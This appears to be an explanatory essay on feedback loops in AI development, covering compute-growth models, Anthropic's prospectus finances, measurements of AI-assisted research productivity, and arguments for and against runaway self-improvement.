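| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 31.6 | 100 | 126 |
| 4 | 56.2 | 1,000 | 2,040 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 10,000 | 43,800 |
| 6 | 86.6 | 100,000 | 1,270,000 |
| Eventual level | 100 | none | none |

With $\rho = 0.5$, compute first grows tenfold, then 3.2-fold, then 1.8-fold, and settles at $b^{1/(1-\rho)} = 100$. With $\rho = 1$ it grows tenfold every time, and with $\rho = 1.1$ growth speeds up, reaching 29-fold in the last step. A $\rho$ of 1 or more does not guarantee growth. With $\rho = 1$, for instance, compute shrinks if $b$ is below 1. In this model $\rho$ is the returns factor $k$, measured in orders of magnitude of compute. In the first column, compute rises by one order of magnitude, then by half of one, then by a quarter.

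The fixed level in that column depends on the assumption that developers buy all their compute afresh for each generation. If chips accumulated and never wore out, compute would grow without limit, though more slowly than exponentially. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the mathematics of these loops, gives a general rule under which, for example, a quantity that grows at a rate proportional to its square root grows as the square of time.

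A second complication is that $b$ can rise. If it doubles every generation because chips get cheaper or investors spend more, compute with $\rho = 0.5$ eventually grows fourfold per generation. An observer who sees only the compute cannot distinguish this from $\rho = 1$ with a constant $b$ of 4, although in the first case growth would stop once the outside help stopped increasing. Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He defines a reproduction number as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. More spending can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress alone is not evidence of a runaway loop. A loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 can also be too weak at first for anyone to notice.

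### Money as feedback

A larger model can bring in the money for its successor if customers or investors value it enough. Anthropic has the best public financial accounts because it issued a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares. The figures below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
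| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion | 14-fold |
| Compute and infrastructure costs | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion | |

Anthropic's revenue was half its compute bill in early 2025 and nearly twice its compute bill a year later. The company made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June. Its headline net loss was $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because the company's rising value made its convertible debt worth more.

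Anthropic's earnings could therefore pay for the compute it was using, but they were far below the cost of the compute it had ordered. Since the end of 2025 it had committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure, under agreements of up to 20 years. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Investors supply much of the difference. The share sale in November raised $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is nearly nine times its compute bill for the first half of the year.

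Amazon and Google had together already invested about $41 billion in Anthropic. They also sell it computing power, so some of that money returns to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Most of the outside money was therefore unspent, and it is mainly for models that do not exist yet.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds the same across the industry, where outside investment pays for most of the laboratories' spending. The loop therefore depends largely on what investors expect, and $\rho$ can change even if the models do not. In October 2026, technology shares fell worldwide because of doubts about whether spending on data centres would pay off quickly, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and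 staggering costs* (2026). Meta was nevertheless trying to raise up to $95 billion from shareholders. Developers have to order computing capacity years ahead, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if growth were fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

It is tempting to read $\rho$ directly from such figures. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its compute costs grew 3.8-fold, and since $3.8^2$ is about 14, that suggests an exponent of 2, well into runaway growth. For the industry, Cunningham and colleagues report revenue growing about threefold a year and training compute four- to fivefold, which suggests an exponent of about 0.7, and a loop that would settle. Neither number is an estimate of $\rho$, for several reasons:

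- Causation also runs the other way. A company with more revenue buys more compute, and every new customer needs compute to serve, which is part of Anthropic's bill.
- Training methods, products and customers' habits changed over the same period, and any of these could have raised revenue without a larger model.
- Revenue depends on how a model compares with its rivals. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 140% to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to users' dislike of several of its new models and to a strong one from OpenAI. What one company gains by taking customers from another, the industry as a whole does not gain.

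To estimate this effect properly, researchers would need cases in which a developer's compute changed for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a late delivery of chips. They would then measure how much the developer's next budget changed as a result. Cunningham and colleagues' list of missing data includes how laboratories' financing responds to better models.

### AI-assisted AI research

The other channel needs no additional money. If a model helps researchers find better methods, effective compute rises even when physical compute stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues collected the laboratories' own measures of this help:

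- Anthropic's technical staff put the effect of its Claude Mythos Preview model on their productivity at about fourfold.
- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by its models, Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026. Models from 2025 had managed 50%.
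- At OpenAI, the share of research compute that went to running coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

These numbers measure activity and opinion more than progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers gave a figure of 1.4 to 2. Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This can be consistent with much faster coding, because people still do the rest of the work at the old speed. If coding takes half the time of a project and AI makes it four times as fast, the project takes 62.5% as long as before, a speed-up of 1.6 times.

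To find out whether such help is enough, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. Three factors multiplied together must exceed 1:

1. **The return to research:** how much faster methods improve when research effort grows faster. Both have grown about threefold a year, so this factor is about 1.
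2. **The response of research to better models:** how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort.
3. **The response of models to better methods:** about 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds 15 points to the index.

The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so moving from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

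To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues look back to February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Anthropic's model of that month. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. The three factors then multiply to 0.56, which corresponds to $k$. The loop would not sustain itself, but an improvement of 1 from outside would still lead to a total of $1 + 0.56 + 0.32 + \dots$, or about 2.3.

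The answer is sensitive to the inputs. Anson Ho's best guess for all software progress is tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, that would raise the first factor to 2.1.

| Progress in methods per year | Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Product of the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 0.28 |
| 3-fold | 4-fold | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2-fold | 0.59 |
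| 10-fold | 4-fold | 1.18 |

The product is more likely below 1, because the last row combines a fast estimate of progress with a productivity figure that is probably too high. But the data are weak, and two of the economists who built the model describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft in their research note for METR.

The third factor assumes that better methods help as much as more compute at any scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important ones help mainly at large compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of the methods' efficiency and the compute itself. With 1,000 units of compute, better methods can raise capability to at most 1,000,000. Research by AI would then stall unless the money loop supplied more compute.

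### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models have become central to building their successors. But he expects friction to offset much of the gain, making progress look closer to linear than exponential.

Part of the friction arises because AI can take over only narrow work. Agents are good at improving a single metric, such as the loss on a test text, but users do not always find the model that scores better more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and track many metrics at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

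Adding agents also helps less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone for 300. Agents running similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be divided limits the speed of the whole. If a tenth of a project depends on one person's judgement, unlimited agents can make it at most ten times as fast. Companies also ration compute, so people will still decide which expensive experiments to run.

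Cunningham and colleagues' model can produce the first kind of friction. If training has two steps that cost 50 units each and AI can improve only one of them, even making that step free would cut the total cost only from 100 to 50. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow again. The argument that agents are limited is convincing as long as people assign the work, but it would weaken if models learned to plan and supervise research themselves. Lambert doubts that this will happen soon, but the present friction doesn't prove that forecast.

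*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up despite diminishing returns, as long as the capacity to do the work grows faster than the work each improvement takes. If the next improvement takes twice as much work but four times as much research labour is available, it arrives in half the time.

### The case for acceleration

The strongest argument for acceleration is that the feedback is probably getting stronger. The 9% gain per point is an average over 16 points, and the early points may have contributed little. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of them would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Nobody has measured how the gain was distributed, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

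In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, acceleration sustains itself when the strengths of the research loop and the money loops add up to more than 1. A research loop of 0.56 and a money loop of 0.5 would be enough, though neither would sustain acceleration alone. Loops can also add up across companies, because laboratories learn from one another. In Burtsev's model, if each of two laboratories got a return of 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, the pair would have a reproduction number of 1.1.

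Companies also have a strong motive to make this happen. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes AI that builds AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

These arguments show that acceleration is possible, not that it has begun. METR's two economists conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a median probability of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor. Even such a system might not accelerate progress if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

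The length of each round limits the speed in any case. Ord shows that capability can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months between successive AI models, the extra progress from the loop can double at most once every ten months, however much compute a laboratory has. Loops that involve the wider economy are slower, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests they may take 5 to 20 years.

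People can also interrupt both loops. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems are safe.

### The loops in the 2010s

In the 2010s, large models helped bring in money for larger ones almost entirely because their results persuaded people to fund more work. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero were not products for sale, so the money for the next large model came from companies' other businesses and from investors impressed by earlier results. In the formula, most of the growth came from a rising $b$, as chips improved and companies became willing to spend more.

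The research loop existed only in isolated cases. Ord's earliest example is from 2016, when Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. Automated architecture search began around the same time. Lambert, a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, remembers immense hype about such methods but says it never changed his own work.

Researchers built on earlier methods, as AlexNet's successors built on AlexNet, and Cunningham and colleagues count this as a separate feedback loop. The loop operates in every field of technology, but in industries from farming to semiconductors its strength is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research effort.
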